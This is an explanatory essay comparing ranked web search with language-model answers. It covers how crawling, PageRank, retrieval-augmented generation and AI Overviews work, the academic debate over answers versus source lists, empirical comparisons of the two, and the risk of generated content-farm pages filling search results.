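# Language models as search engines: generated answers, ranked web results and the filtering of generated text

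## How ranked results and generated answers are made

A web search engine takes a few words from a user, called the query, and returns an ordered list of links to existing pages. Google, which handles about nine in ten searches in the United States, has worked this way since 1998. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more text, can instead write an answer themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such answers familiar, and in May 2024 Google began putting generated summaries above its links.

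The same models can also write web pages cheaply and in bulk, and search engines find those pages along with everyone else's. Some people want generated answers to replace ranked results (a group of Google researchers proposed replacing the index with a model in 2021), and some think the ranked list serves users better. Others expect generated pages to swamp the list whatever anyone prefers. Much of the dispute depends on how each kind of result is produced, which is easiest to see by following one query through both processes. Google's documentation gives a suitable example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

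### From the query to a list of links

A search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. In its guide to how search works, Google describes programs called crawlers, which follow links from pages they have already visited to new ones and download what they find. There is no central register of web pages, so the crawling never ends. Google then groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent each group, and stores its analysis of the text in the index, a very large database.

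Search engines do not index every page. In the antitrust case *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google scores the pages it crawls and tries to exclude those without value to users, especially spam. Removing duplicates alone reduces about a trillion links to the 100 billion that Google processes for possible indexing.

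The index works much like the one at the back of a book. For each word it lists the pages that contain it, so the engine can find pages with both "lawn" and "weeds" without going back to the web. Brin and Page's 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, describes the first version of Google, which they built as doctoral students at Stanford. Its index recorded each word's position on the page, its rough font size and whether it had capitals, so a page with "lawn" and "weeds" side by side in a large heading could rank above one that mentioned them far apart in small print. Google also treated the words of a link as part of the description of the page it led to, because Brin and Page thought other people often describe a page better than its owner does.

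Word matching still misses a good page called "Getting dandelions out of turf", which contains neither "lawn" nor "weeds". Google now also uses a model named RankEmbed. According to the District Court, it can find suitable pages even when the query lacks certain terms. Such models turn the query and the page into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. RankEmbed helped most with rare queries.

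Matching words leaves far too many candidates, and it is easy to cheat. MacKenzie (2025) recounts in *The Future of Search* how site owners in the 1990s stuffed their pages with irrelevant words, often in the same colour as the background, so that a search for "skiing" could bring up links to pornography. To address these problems, Brin and Page scored each page by the links pointing to it, giving more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked. They called this score PageRank.

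They explained it with an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random, never goes back, and now and then gets bored and jumps to some random page. A page's PageRank is the share of the surfer's time spent there. In the usual setting the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. For a web of N pages, the score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

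where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is 0.85. (Brin and Page printed the first term without dividing by N, which makes the scores add up to the number of pages instead of to one.)

Suppose the web has three pages. A university's weed guide links to a gardening blog. The blog links to the guide and also to a shop that sells weedkiller, and the shop links to the guide. Give each page a third of the surfer's time to begin with, and apply the formula over and over:

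| Page | Links from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | blog, shop | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.397 |
| Blog | guide | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.454 | 0.388 |
| Shop | blog | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.215 |

In the first round the guide gets 0.05 from random jumps, plus 0.85 times the sum of half the blog's score and all of the shop's, which makes 0.475. Over further rounds the scores fluctuate and then settle. The blog and the shop have one incoming link each, but the blog ends up with nearly twice the shop's score because its link comes from the strongest page, which links nowhere else. The shop gets only half of the blog's weight, since the blog also links to the guide. The calculation does not take into account whether the guide's advice on killing weeds works.

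PageRank is now one of many signals. Internal documents in the antitrust case describe it as an input to a broader quality score, most of which Google derives from the page itself. Clicks also matter a great deal. Google logs which results people choose, how long they hover and how quickly they come back, and a system called Navboost adds up the clicks for each query in what one engineer called a giant table. If people return at once from the first lawn result but not from the third, that counts in the third result's favour. In an October 2017 presentation, Google staff described the ten links as a way of quietly asking the user "Which result is best?", with the click as the answer.

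So the engine scores pages by proxies such as wording, links, clicks and resemblance to pages that human raters liked, and does not check whether their claims are true. Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking, told colleagues as much at a staff meeting in December 2016, in slides that Google (2023) had to disclose for the trial: "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He added that the method breaks down when a document is new, recently changed or rarely shown, because few people have reacted to it yet. In the decade since, models like RankEmbed have become much better at working out what a page is about. But identifying a page as being about killing dandelions does not establish that its method works.

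Links and clicks are not arbitrary proxies, because they record the judgements of many people, some of whom have presumably tried the advice. But those people can be wrong together, links and clicks can be bought, and a sound new page may have no links. With a ranked list, the user makes the final judgement by choosing from several named sources.

### From the query to a written answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. Tokens are short words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "To clear weeds from a lawn, start by", a model might give high probabilities to "mowing", "pulling" and "identifying", and a very low one to "singing".

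The probabilities come from training. Developers start with an untrained network of billions of adjustable numbers, show it enormous amounts of text, mostly from the public web, and adjust the numbers automatically to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions followed by good answers, so that it answers the lawn query instead of continuing it with, for example, more questions about lawns.

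When the model answers from this training alone, the result is a closed-book answer. For the lawn it will probably be decent, because thousands of web pages repeat the common advice. After hearing expert testimony, the District Court set out three limits: a model cannot give a factual response about something absent from its training data, it does worse on facts that rarely appear there, and it loses some of the information it was trained on. The training data also ends at a certain date, and retraining takes weeks or months. If a town banned a popular weedkiller last month, a closed-book answer will not reflect the ban.

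The model will often answer anyway, and just as fluently. Its training rewards likely continuations, and a false sentence about which weedkiller is legal can be as likely, word by word, as a true one. Nick Turley of OpenAI told the court that these errors, known as hallucinations, are "maybe probable to be true but not actually true". Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from its fluency. Crude spam is often recognizable by how it looks, but a made-up herbicide rule is as well written as a real one.

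The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking pages up first and having the model write from them. For the lawn query it goes roughly like this:

1. The model turns the user's words into search queries. It often writes several at once, a step that Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google suggests that the lawn query might set off one search for the best weedkillers, another for "remove weeds without chemicals" and a third about stopping weeds from growing in the first place.
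2. A search engine runs them and returns pages from its index. To supply its Gemini models, Google uses a faster system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary search and ranks them less well.
3. Software places text from those pages in the model's input, next to the original question.
4. The model writes its answer by the same next-token prediction as before, except that the retrieved text now makes some continuations far more likely than others. It attaches links to pages that it drew on.

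Looking up pages helps with both weaknesses of the closed-book answer, since the model can now read about last month's ban and no longer has to rely on its memory for rare facts. The model can still make things up, as the District Court found. It can misread a page, merge two pages that disagree, or fall back on what it absorbed in training and attach a link to it. Companies call the whole procedure "grounding", which can be confusing, because a claim is grounded only if the cited page supports it, and the lookup does not guarantee that.

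The procedure also depends heavily on ranked search. A Microsoft witness testified that these products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. If an inaccurate page about lawn care has good links and many clicks, retrieval can bring its errors into the answer, where readers no longer see the design or web address that might have warned them. The model may detect the errors, particularly when other retrieved pages contradict them, but it cannot test the advice itself.

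### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

Google sells no separate product called "generated answers"; it has put them in more than one place, and so have its competitors.

An AI Overview is a summary on Google's ordinary results page, usually at the very top, with links to some of the pages behind it and the ranked results underneath. Google shows it for some queries, without users asking for it. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. Overviews appeared on 51.5% of a sample of ordinary users' queries, 94.6% of complicated explanatory questions taken from Reddit, and 17.4% of shopping keywords.

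AI Mode, also from Google, is a separate conversational search in which a generated answer replaces the list of results and users can ask follow-up questions. Google's chief executive testified that people ask it longer questions than they ask ordinary search.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini began as general assistants that also write code or draft letters, and gained web search later. Depending on the question and the settings, they may search the web or answer without searching. Perplexity, a smaller company, built its chatbot around search from the start. It runs the search, ranks the passages it retrieves, and has a language model write an answer from them with citations.

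Generated answers mostly draw on different pages from the ranked results, and from each other. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources used by AI Overviews and by Gemini with search switched on against the first page of ranked results. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the Overview or the ranked results appeared in both. The figure was 16% for Gemini and the ranked results, and 11% for Gemini and the Overviews, which run on a related model. Fan-out probably explains part of this, since a search for "remove weeds without chemicals" will find pages that the user's own wording would not. The AI Overviews also varied more than the ranked results when the researchers ran the same query twice, so two people asking the same question may get different advice from different sources.

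### Two kinds of filtering

People who talk about "filtering" in this area can mean two quite different things.

A page filter keeps unwanted pages out of a search index or pushes them down the ranking. Google's spam score is one example, and the enforcement of its policy against "scaled content abuse" is another. That policy covers, for example, making a separate page for every wording of the lawn question mainly to manipulate rankings. When people ask whether search engines can keep out pages that language models wrote, they are asking about page filters.

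An answer filter selects, rejects or withholds what the model has written, or is about to write, before the user sees it. Google has a simple one for AI Overviews. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that an Overview appears when the company thinks it is "both high quality information and a net add to the page". Otherwise the user gets only the links.

Bad sources and inaccurate summaries are separate problems. Even a perfect page filter would not prevent a model from misstating a good page, and an answer filter that only compares the answer with its sources will pass a faithful summary of a bad one.

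### How search earns money

Google sells ad space on its results page but does not accept payment for a higher place in the ranked results. Advertisers bid on search terms, so a weedkiller company might bid on "lawn weeds", and an automatic auction settles whose ads appear and roughly what they cost. The advertiser typically pays only when someone clicks. MacKenzie notes that these ads have supplied most of Google's income since its earliest years. The gardening blog in the ranked results pays Google nothing for its visitors and makes money by showing them ads or selling them something. AI Overviews usually sit at the very top of the page, where, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, the highest-paying advertisers normally appear.

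## Should a search engine answer, or point to sources?

Google now gives both an answer and a list of sources on the same page for about half of ordinary queries. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already arguing over which of the two a search engine should give. A group at Google thought a single model could replace the whole search engine and answer queries directly. Critics replied that people lose something when an answer replaces a list of sources. Companies have since adopted ideas from both sides, and Google maintains that nobody has to choose.

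### The case for an answer

In July 2020 the entrepreneur Paras Chopra posted a video of a search engine he had built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. He wrote that for any query it returned "the exact answer AND the corresponding URL". Growth Memo's *The impact of GPT-3 on Google Search, a complex-adaptive system*, an article for search marketers, includes his post with other GPT-3 demonstrations from that month. GPT-3 could not look up pages. Unless Chopra added a search step, the model generated the URL as it did the answer, by predicting one token after another, so the page might not support the answer or might not exist.

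A year later, Metzler, Tay and two colleagues at Google Research worked out what a serious version would need in *Rethinking Search* (2021). They presented the paper as a research proposal, not as a plan for any Google product.

Metzler and colleagues start from the idea that a person with a question would like to ask an expert. Experts are seldom available, so people turn to a search engine, which gives them references to read. That works for finding a company's home page or a shop, but to answer a question the user has to open several pages, judge them and put an answer together. Metzler and colleagues regard ranking itself as a symptom of the problem, because an engine only needs to rank when it returns a selection of possible answers, and sorting through them puts "a rather significant cognitive burden" on the user.

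"Rethinking Search" (2021) uses the example query "what are the health benefits and risks of red wine". A search engine returns a list of relevant documents, while a language model of the time wrote a fluent paragraph without sources. The paper proposes a system that would set out the evidence for both benefits and risks and cite a source for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. It calls existing models "dilettantes" because they seemed to know a lot but could not back it up. A "domain expert", as the paper uses the term, is a system whose answers match a human expert's in quality, whether or not the system understands anything.

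Metzler and colleagues wanted one model to replace the separate stages of a search engine. Training the model on the whole collection of pages would replace indexing, and running it on a query would replace retrieval and ranking.

An ordinary language model cannot do this, because it learns which words go together but keeps no record of the pages they came from. The proposed remedy was a "corpus model", which would also learn how words relate to documents and how documents relate to each other. One way to build it is to give each page its own identifier in the model's vocabulary, so that the model can output the identifier like a word. The model could then respond to a query with the identifiers of relevant pages, as in ordinary search, or answer a question and cite pages by their identifiers. Given an identifier, it could summarize that page or name similar ones.

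One difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. If the model stored 1,000 numbers per entry, giving each of Google's 100 billion candidate pages its own entry would take 100 trillion numbers, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3 had in total. Metzler and colleagues suggested building identifiers out of smaller pieces, as models already do with long words, but they left the question open.

They also listed many other shortcomings of models. Models could not support an answer by pointing to documents, and they made things up. Nobody knew a good way to add new pages, because training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, and researchers had mostly studied remedies on toy problems. Deleting pages was even harder, because a search engine may be legally required to remove every trace of a page. Models were unreliable at sums, dates and distances. When a model gave bad results,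 engineers often could not tell what to change, whereas with a word-based index they could usually find the fault and write a rule to fix it. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure the quality of an answer that had to be fair and readable as well as correct.

Some of these gaps have closed. Current models can do arithmetic and much harder mathematics, and they can cite pages. But the main products that cite current web pages find them by searching an index, the part Metzler and colleagues hoped to eliminate.

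### The case for the list

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) replied to Metzler and colleagues and to two conversational systems that Google had announced in 2021. In the technical part of their reply, they argued that language models learn only the form of language, so expecting one to reason about numbers or time was a category error. That part has aged badly. They also thought that a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances in technology" to stand in for a librarian who asks what a person really needs. Chatbots now routinely ask clarifying questions, though not always when they should.

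Their main argument does not depend on how good the models are. Its first premise is that people search for many reasons, of which looking something up is only one. "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" is a lookup. Someone who has hiked Mount Adams and wants to know how to prepare differently for Mount Fuji is exploring. Shah and Bender use a scheme by the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, which describes a searcher in four ways:

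- The person is searching for something known, or scanning.
- They want to select an item, or to learn.
- They can specify what they want, or would only recognize it.
- They are after the information itself, or information about the sources.

The combinations make 16 strategies, and people switch between them in the course of one task.

The second premise is that many of these strategies require seeing a range of sources, with some sign of who produced each. Someone at risk of losing their home might search "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has pages on this from local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list lets the person see what kinds of help exist, while a paragraph blended from some of those pages does not. Similarly, someone buying a mattress may not yet know what one should cost or which features matter. They work out their criteria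 by looking at mattresses, so an answer to "What is the best mattress?" comes too early.

Shah and Bender's third premise is that people leave things out of a query because they do not know those things matter. In the US, which 24-hour nurse line a person can call depends on their hospital or insurance plan. Many websites invite "you" to call at any hour, but the offer is only for their own patients. A list of results shows the names of the organizations, so the user might notice the restriction, while a generated answer may give one phone number and omit the restriction. Bender told the University of Washington that a friend had this problem, waiting on hold for a long time before reaching a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong plan.

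They conclude that a single answer makes search less flexible, even though conversation seems more flexible than keywords. The answer sounds final, and it hides the range of sources and how much support each view has. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak, when it should have challenged the question. A false answer can also send the user down a path that is hard to back out of. They accept that a single answer can serve someone who wants a known item, but they see dangers even here, such as a confident reply to a question about how much alcohol one can drink while taking OxyContin.

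A generated answer can offer several options, such as six mattresses with prices and links. It can also separate charities from predatory companies, which a frightened tenant may not manage to do. But the user then relies on the model's criteria and its judgment of which companies are predatory. Metzler and colleagues see making these judgments as a burden to lift from users. Shah and Bender think people learn by making them, and that a search engine should help them judge better. I doubt any error rate would fully settle this disagreement, which is partly about what search is for.

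Users may not explore much of a results page. Grossman and colleagues cite research that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results, so most people consider about ten links, and often fewer. Someone who reads ten titles and opens one has still seen a wider range of sources than someone who reads one generated paragraph, though perhaps not much wider. Shah and Bender criticize today's results page for its advertising incentives and for the way misinformation can appear beside credible sources. They would like search to be run as a public service.

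### Models that work over retrieved pages

The Stanford researchers Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia had meanwhile proposed keeping the list of results and using language models to improve it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published their article, *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search*, in 2021.

Their main concern was provenance, meaning a reliable record of where information came from. A closed-book model asked when Stanford was founded might reply "1891", although the university was founded in 1885 and took its first students in 1891. If the user asks for a source, the model may name the university's website, but that reply is also generated text and deserves no more trust than the date, so the user still has to look for the page.

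In their alternative, the engine matches pages to queries by meaning, using a model like RankEmbed. Their own system, ColBERT, is fast because it processes the pages in advance and compares a query with them only at the end. The engine then returns a ranked list with the relevant passages highlighted. It can also combine passages into an answer, as long as each part links to its source. For example, if a user asks which Hall of Fame player was named best player in a game that the baseball umpire Red Flaherty worked, the engine might reply that Sandy Koufax entered the Hall in 1972, that he was the best player of the 1965 World Series, and that Flaherty umpired in that series, with a separate link for each fact. A related Stanford system raised the best score on HoVer, a test that requires combining several pages, from 15% to 57%, so the method was promising but far from dependable.

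Keeping the index also solves the updating problem that Metzler and colleagues had left open. When a new president takes office, the engine reprocesses one page in a few milliseconds. Retraining GPT-3 would have taken months and probably more than $10 million. Removing a page from the index is just as simple, whereas nobody could reliably remove its contents from a trained model.

Companies now use retrieval-augmented generation for nearly all their search products, and it technically resembles the Stanford design. But AI Mode's output is closer to what Metzler and colleagues wanted, a written answer with references and no list of results. AI Mode also lacks a safeguard of the Stanford design, which took all its information from specific pages.

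### Google's case for both

Google puts answers above ranked results and says that this is good for both users and websites. Reid (2025) makes the company's fullest argument for this in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Reid argues that people who see AI Overviews search more often and ask longer questions, and that each Overview adds links to the page, so websites have more chances of a visit. Some users will read the answer and leave, as with "when is the next full moon", but Reid points out that Google had long answered simple questions such as sports scores directly. Others, Reid says, use the answer as a starting point and then click to learn more.

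In an interview reported by PPC Land, an advertising trade site, Reid also explained why answers should produce more searches. She said people drop many questions because finding the answer seems like too much trouble, and they will ask some of them if asking becomes easier and the answers improve.

Google's figures give this account limited support. In *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Kanchwala reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI features with the strongest annual growth in queries for five years and said that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that he also put AI Mode above 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews above 2.5 billion. But Google shows Overviews without asking, so the larger number is weak evidence of what people prefer.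 The PC Gamer writer hides them with a browser extension. Query growth is also ambiguous, since someone who gets a poor answer may search again.

Reid's claim about better visits depends on her definition of "quality clicks" as those where the user does not quickly return to the results. She wrote that Google was sending slightly more of them than a year earlier. In a later interview, covered in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. Those visits may be worth little to Google's users, but a site that lives on advertising may have earned something from them. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted that her 2025 post also left out how many queries lead to a click at all. Independent measurements of clicks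 are much less favourable.

The balance between the answer and the list has also been shifting. In July 2026 Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode". Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that by the end of August some Overviews on desktop computers were opening at full length, with a box inviting the user to continue in AI Mode. Users had previously seen the box only after expanding the Overview. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, reported that in November Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between AI Mode and ordinary search. The switch lets people go back to the list, but the longer Overviews push it further down the page.

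### What the two formats return

Two large studies have compared ranked results with generated answers. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 through Google's ranked search and five generative systems: AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 11,500-query comparison by Grossman and colleagues found that ranked results and generated answers share few sources.

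That finding sounds alarming, but the researchers also compared Google's ranked results with those of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of a list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A1 + p × A2 + p² × A3 + …)

Here A1 is 1 if two lists have the same first result and 0 otherwise, A2 is the share of the first two results they have in common, and so on, and p is 0.9. Two lists score 0.9 if they differ only in the order of their first two results, and above 0.99 if they differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth. Google's ranked results scored 0.23 against AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini, but only 0.14 against Bing on a smaller sample of 100 queries. Two ranked lists can therefore disagree more than a list and an answer do, and a difference in sources doesn't show that one set is worse.

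The kinds of sources differ somewhat. Ranked results favoured well-known websites, especially in first place, and cited government and educational institutions more often. Generated answers drew more on obscure sites and on Google's own, such as YouTube. Grossman and colleagues did not find that generated answers used more inherently bad sites, such as those with security threats. For queries about US politicians, 10.6% of the rated sources in the ranked results had questionable credibility, against 11.4% for Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Only about half the sources had ratings. The difference between ranked results and Overviews is too small to support a strong conclusion.

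| Grossman and colleagues' measure | Ranked results | AI Overviews | Gemini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-placed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| RBO between two runs of the same query | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| RBO after a trivial rewording | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The ranked list has a clearer advantage in stability, shown in the lower half of the table. The rewordings were as slight as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, and when an Overview's sources changed, its text tended to change too. Kirsten and colleagues also found the list more stable over a longer period. When queries were repeated two months apart, ranked results had 45% of pages in common and Overviews had 18%.

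Kirsten and colleagues asked each system questions that could only be answered yes, no or mixed, then repeated them five minutes later. Even with the models' randomness reduced where possible, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. For example, Google's Overview first answered, correctly, that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later answered that it does.

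Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to pick out the concepts in each system's output and found that generated answers and ranked results covered similar shares of a query's concepts. Ranked results averaged 78%, and the generative systems between 71% and 78%. So Metzler and colleagues were right that one answer can hold about as much as a page of results, at least if the user reads only titles and snippets, which is all the researchers counted for the ranked list. The full pages contain more. But five results usually provided most of the coverage, which weakens the idea that people need an answer built from dozens of pages.

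Ranked results did better than generated answers when the query was vague. For the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, such as "what is an example of inequality?", ranked results covered 67% of the concepts, Overviews 55%, and GPT-4o with optional search 48%. Reid herself has given a similar example, in which someone who types "falafel" may want a recipe, a restaurant, a definition or the calorie count. A list can serve several of these needs at once, while a generated answer has to guess which one the person has or cover them all briefly.

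Disputed questions give some support to Shah and Bender's point about range. Over half of the generated answers to the yes-or-no questions favored yes, while all ten snippets in the ranked results took the same position for only 16% of queries. Part of this gap is to be expected, because ten separate snippets will agree less often than one text agrees with itself, but users of the list do usually see disagreement. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of Overviews on debate topics, such as whether to restrict meat-eating to reduce global warming, opened with a yes or a no, compared with only 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Since Overviews run on a related model, a company can apparently change how often its system takes sides.

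Searching before answering also matters more for some questions than others. GPT-4o with optional search correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. But when the death of the boxer Ricky Hatton was in the news, it answered that he was alive.

Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and neither tested AI Mode, so the exact figures have probably changed. Neither study observed users, so they can show that an answer contains less disagreement than a list of results, but not that people who read the answer understand less.

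### Where the positions part

An answer can replace the list of results only if it is correct and its citations support it. Researchers can check each claim in an answer, and can test whether a filter catches errors without withholding too many good answers. A low error rate would largely settle the argument about lookups. It would help less with the tenant's or the mattress buyer's search, where the complaint is about what the answer leaves out.

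Evaluating Google's position requires finding out what people do after reading an answer. Comparing the same kinds of searches with and without an Overview would show whether websites gain or lose visits. The comparison also bears on Shah and Bender's worry, since someone who opens no sources cannot compare them closely. To learn whether that person ends up knowing less, researchers would have to test what people know afterwards.

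People who prefer ranked lists to generated answers have to assume that the listed pages are worth comparing. If generated pages take over the top results and filters cannot remove them, a list offers ten versions of much the same text. Answers built from those pages would also be worse. Researchers can count how many generated pages reach the top results.

Finally, both the answers and the pages behind them need funding. A publisher that loses readers may stop publishing, or may refuse to let models use its work. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared repeatedly in Google's ranked results and Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 had used a setting that denies Google permission to use their pages for Gemini.

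## The argument that generated pages will fill search results

Some people expect language models to ruin the web pages that ranked results and generated answers both depend on, because the models make it almost free to write something plausible about any topic people might look up.

Suppose someone searches for "can I kill dandelions with a hair dryer". If nobody has written about this, a search engine will probably return general advice on dandelions that never mentions hair dryers. The poor match is useful because it lets the user infer that the web has no answer. Once generated pages are everywhere, the top result might be a page that a model wrote to fit the query, even though nobody has tried the method. It might be titled "How I cleared my dandelions with a hair dryer" and include an author's name, a recommended heat setting and a paragraph about wet soil.

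### From cheap text to a full results page

The argument starts from the fact that website owners can buy SEO tools that estimate what people search for. A site therefore needs pages only for the questions people ask, rather than for every possible question. If a model can write a long page for a few cents, the owner no longer has to decide which of those questions deserve one.

A site owner can even skip the research and let the model invent the questions. AI Weirdness' *Baltimore Orioles effect* describes a page headed "Will Orioles Eat Jelly With Ants In It?", whose answer confuses the birds with the baseball team and says that the Orioles often eat jellybeans. According to the blog, a model almost certainly wrote the question as well as the answer. Current models write far better, but the method is the same.

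The pages also have to rank. Google judges a page largely by proxies for quality, and a generated page can score well on several of them. It can have the query's exact words in its title, cover every related subtopic and copy the layout of pages that already rank well. Links and clicks are harder to get, but pages competing for a rare query also have few of them.

Few people look beyond the first page of results, so every generated page that reaches it pushes another page out of sight. If enough generated pages reach it, the first page contains little else.

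So some generated pages will rank. Generated pages will fill the results only if search engines fail to respond and those pages keep earning enough to cover their costs.

People may stop trusting sites that give them useless answers, but this check works best when readers quickly discover that an answer is bad. Someone who tries to kill a dandelion with a hair dryer will find out within a week or two whether it worked, but by then the site has shown its ads, and the search engine has recorded a click from a person who seemed satisfied. The reader may not remember the site's name, and the owner can open another site under a new one. If a site gives a wrong answer about whether a weedkiller is safe for bees, most readers will never find out.

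The search engine could also write the pages itself. It already has the query, so it would not need to guess what people want to know, and it could generate a result whenever the web has no good match. AI Overviews come close to this, although Google labels them and adds links. A large company has more reason to avoid dangerous advice than an anonymous site does, because people can sue it and its name is on every page. It is less clear whether the company would rather admit that it found no good results than give a pleasing answer.

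### Content farms before language models

Companies were doing most of this long before language models could write. The best-known was Demand Media, founded in 2006, which owned the advice site eHow. According to a 2009 *Wired* profile quoted in *Discover*, it chose topics with an algorithm that mined nearly a terabyte of search data, traffic patterns and advertising rates to work out what people wanted to know and what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answer. The journalism institute Poynter (2009) reported that the company estimated each piece's revenue before anyone produced it, and according to Nieman Lab, it commissioned only those it expected to earn back their cost.

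Demand Media produced more than 5,000 articles and videos a day with 13,000 freelance writers, editors and producers, according to RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011). A writer earned around $15 for an article of a few hundred words, though CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* put the pay at $7 to $10. Mitchell (2010), in *Lack of demand for Demand Media*, singled out the title "How to Calculate Age From Birthdate".

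So people could already find queries in bulk and write pages to fit them, and those pages ranked well enough to support a large company. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) reported that Demand's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, had found that topics chosen by algorithm could bring in 4.9 times the revenue of topics chosen by editors.

It is less clear how profitable the whole operation was. When Demand Media filed to sell shares in 2010, it reported that eHow articles from the third quarter of 2008 had earned a 58% annual return by June 2010. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010) warned that the company might have picked its best quarter. Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reported that the company as a whole lost $22 million on $198 million of sales in 2009. Much of its revenue came from registering web addresses.

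Google then changed its ranking with the Panda update of 2011, which *The enshittification of online search* (2025), a study of search quality, describes as the first major change to search that Google announced publicly. By mid-April 2011, Demand Media's sites were receiving 0.34% of the traffic leaving Google, 40% less than at the start of the year, according to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google*. The company had been worth more than $2 billion at its peak, but by December 2013 it was worth about a quarter of that and had gone through several rounds of layoffs, according to ArnoldIT's *Demand Media and the Decline of the Content Farm* (2013), citing *Variety*.

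This is good evidence that a search engine can hurt a business built on cheap pages. But Demand Media was an easy target because it was a single company with famous sites and had advertised its method. SEO Book's writer thought hardly anyone would have cared about content farms if they had not marketed themselves as sleazy, and noted that few people discussed the problem before the *Wired* profile. Thousands of small sites with no common owner would be harder to notice.

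Panda did not end the problem either. The programmer Dan Luu graded Google, Bing, three smaller search engines and ChatGPT on six simple queries, including "ad blocker", "Why do wider tires have better grip?" and a snow forecast for Vancouver in winter 2023. Luu turned off ad blocking and counted ads as results, since many users cannot tell them apart. Google's results were graded terrible for two queries, very bad for one and bad for three. Bing's were great for "download firefox" but terrible for four of the others. Six queries graded by one person are not enough to judge search quality in general, but most of the bad pages seemed to predate language models.

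One site invented a snow forecast to attract visitors to its ads. Another predicted a cold, snowy winter, the opposite of the real forecast, apparently to sell snow removal. For "ad blocker", Google returned a video by someone who searched for an ad-blocking extension, clicked the first result and told viewers the extension was "officially from Google" because it came first. The video had 14,000 views.

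Luu also explains that clicks do not correct such errors, because they lead to the best result only if users can recognize it. Most users of an ad blocker cannot tell a good one from a scam, and human raters have the same difficulty. This weakens the reply about abandoned sites. Clicks can count against an obviously useless page, but a plausible wrong page may keep its visitors.

Luu thought Marginalia, a search engine built by one person, did surprisingly well. When it had no good answer, it tended to return nothing or something plainly irrelevant, and it returned fewer scams than the other search engines. That would be the right behaviour for the hair dryer query.

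### When everyone can write well

Language models let content farms produce pages without paying writers. In July 2020, when GPT-3 was new, Kevin Indig asked in Growth Memo what would happen if it could produce high-quality text in unlimited amounts. He expected a few companies to gain a brief advantage by using it first. Cheap software would soon offer it to everyone, and good text would then no longer distinguish one page from another.

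Indig compared this with HTTPS, the secure connection that nearly all websites now have. A site is at a disadvantage without it but does not get ahead by having it. Text would likewise become a minimum requirement, and search engines would give it less weight. He was thinking mainly of generic text, such as the paragraphs at the bottom of an online shop's category pages.

Indig argued that Google reacts to what people do to it. A machine that predicted the stock market would move prices with its trades and make its own predictions wrong. Similarly, if a model learned to write whatever ranks, Google would adjust and that writing would stop ranking. He added that Google weights its signals differently for different queries, so no single formula works for all of them.

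This is a strong objection to the idea that a page can rise on its text alone. If a thousand sites publish equally good pages about dandelions, Google has to use something other than the text to choose the first ten. But the stock market comparison is incomplete. Traders who misjudge a price lose money, which corrects the market. Google relies on clicks, raters and engineers to correct its ranking, and none of these will correct for a false page that looks right. The ranking may also adjust too late. Indig himself imagined feeding search results back to a model, which would keep rewriting a page until it ranked higher.

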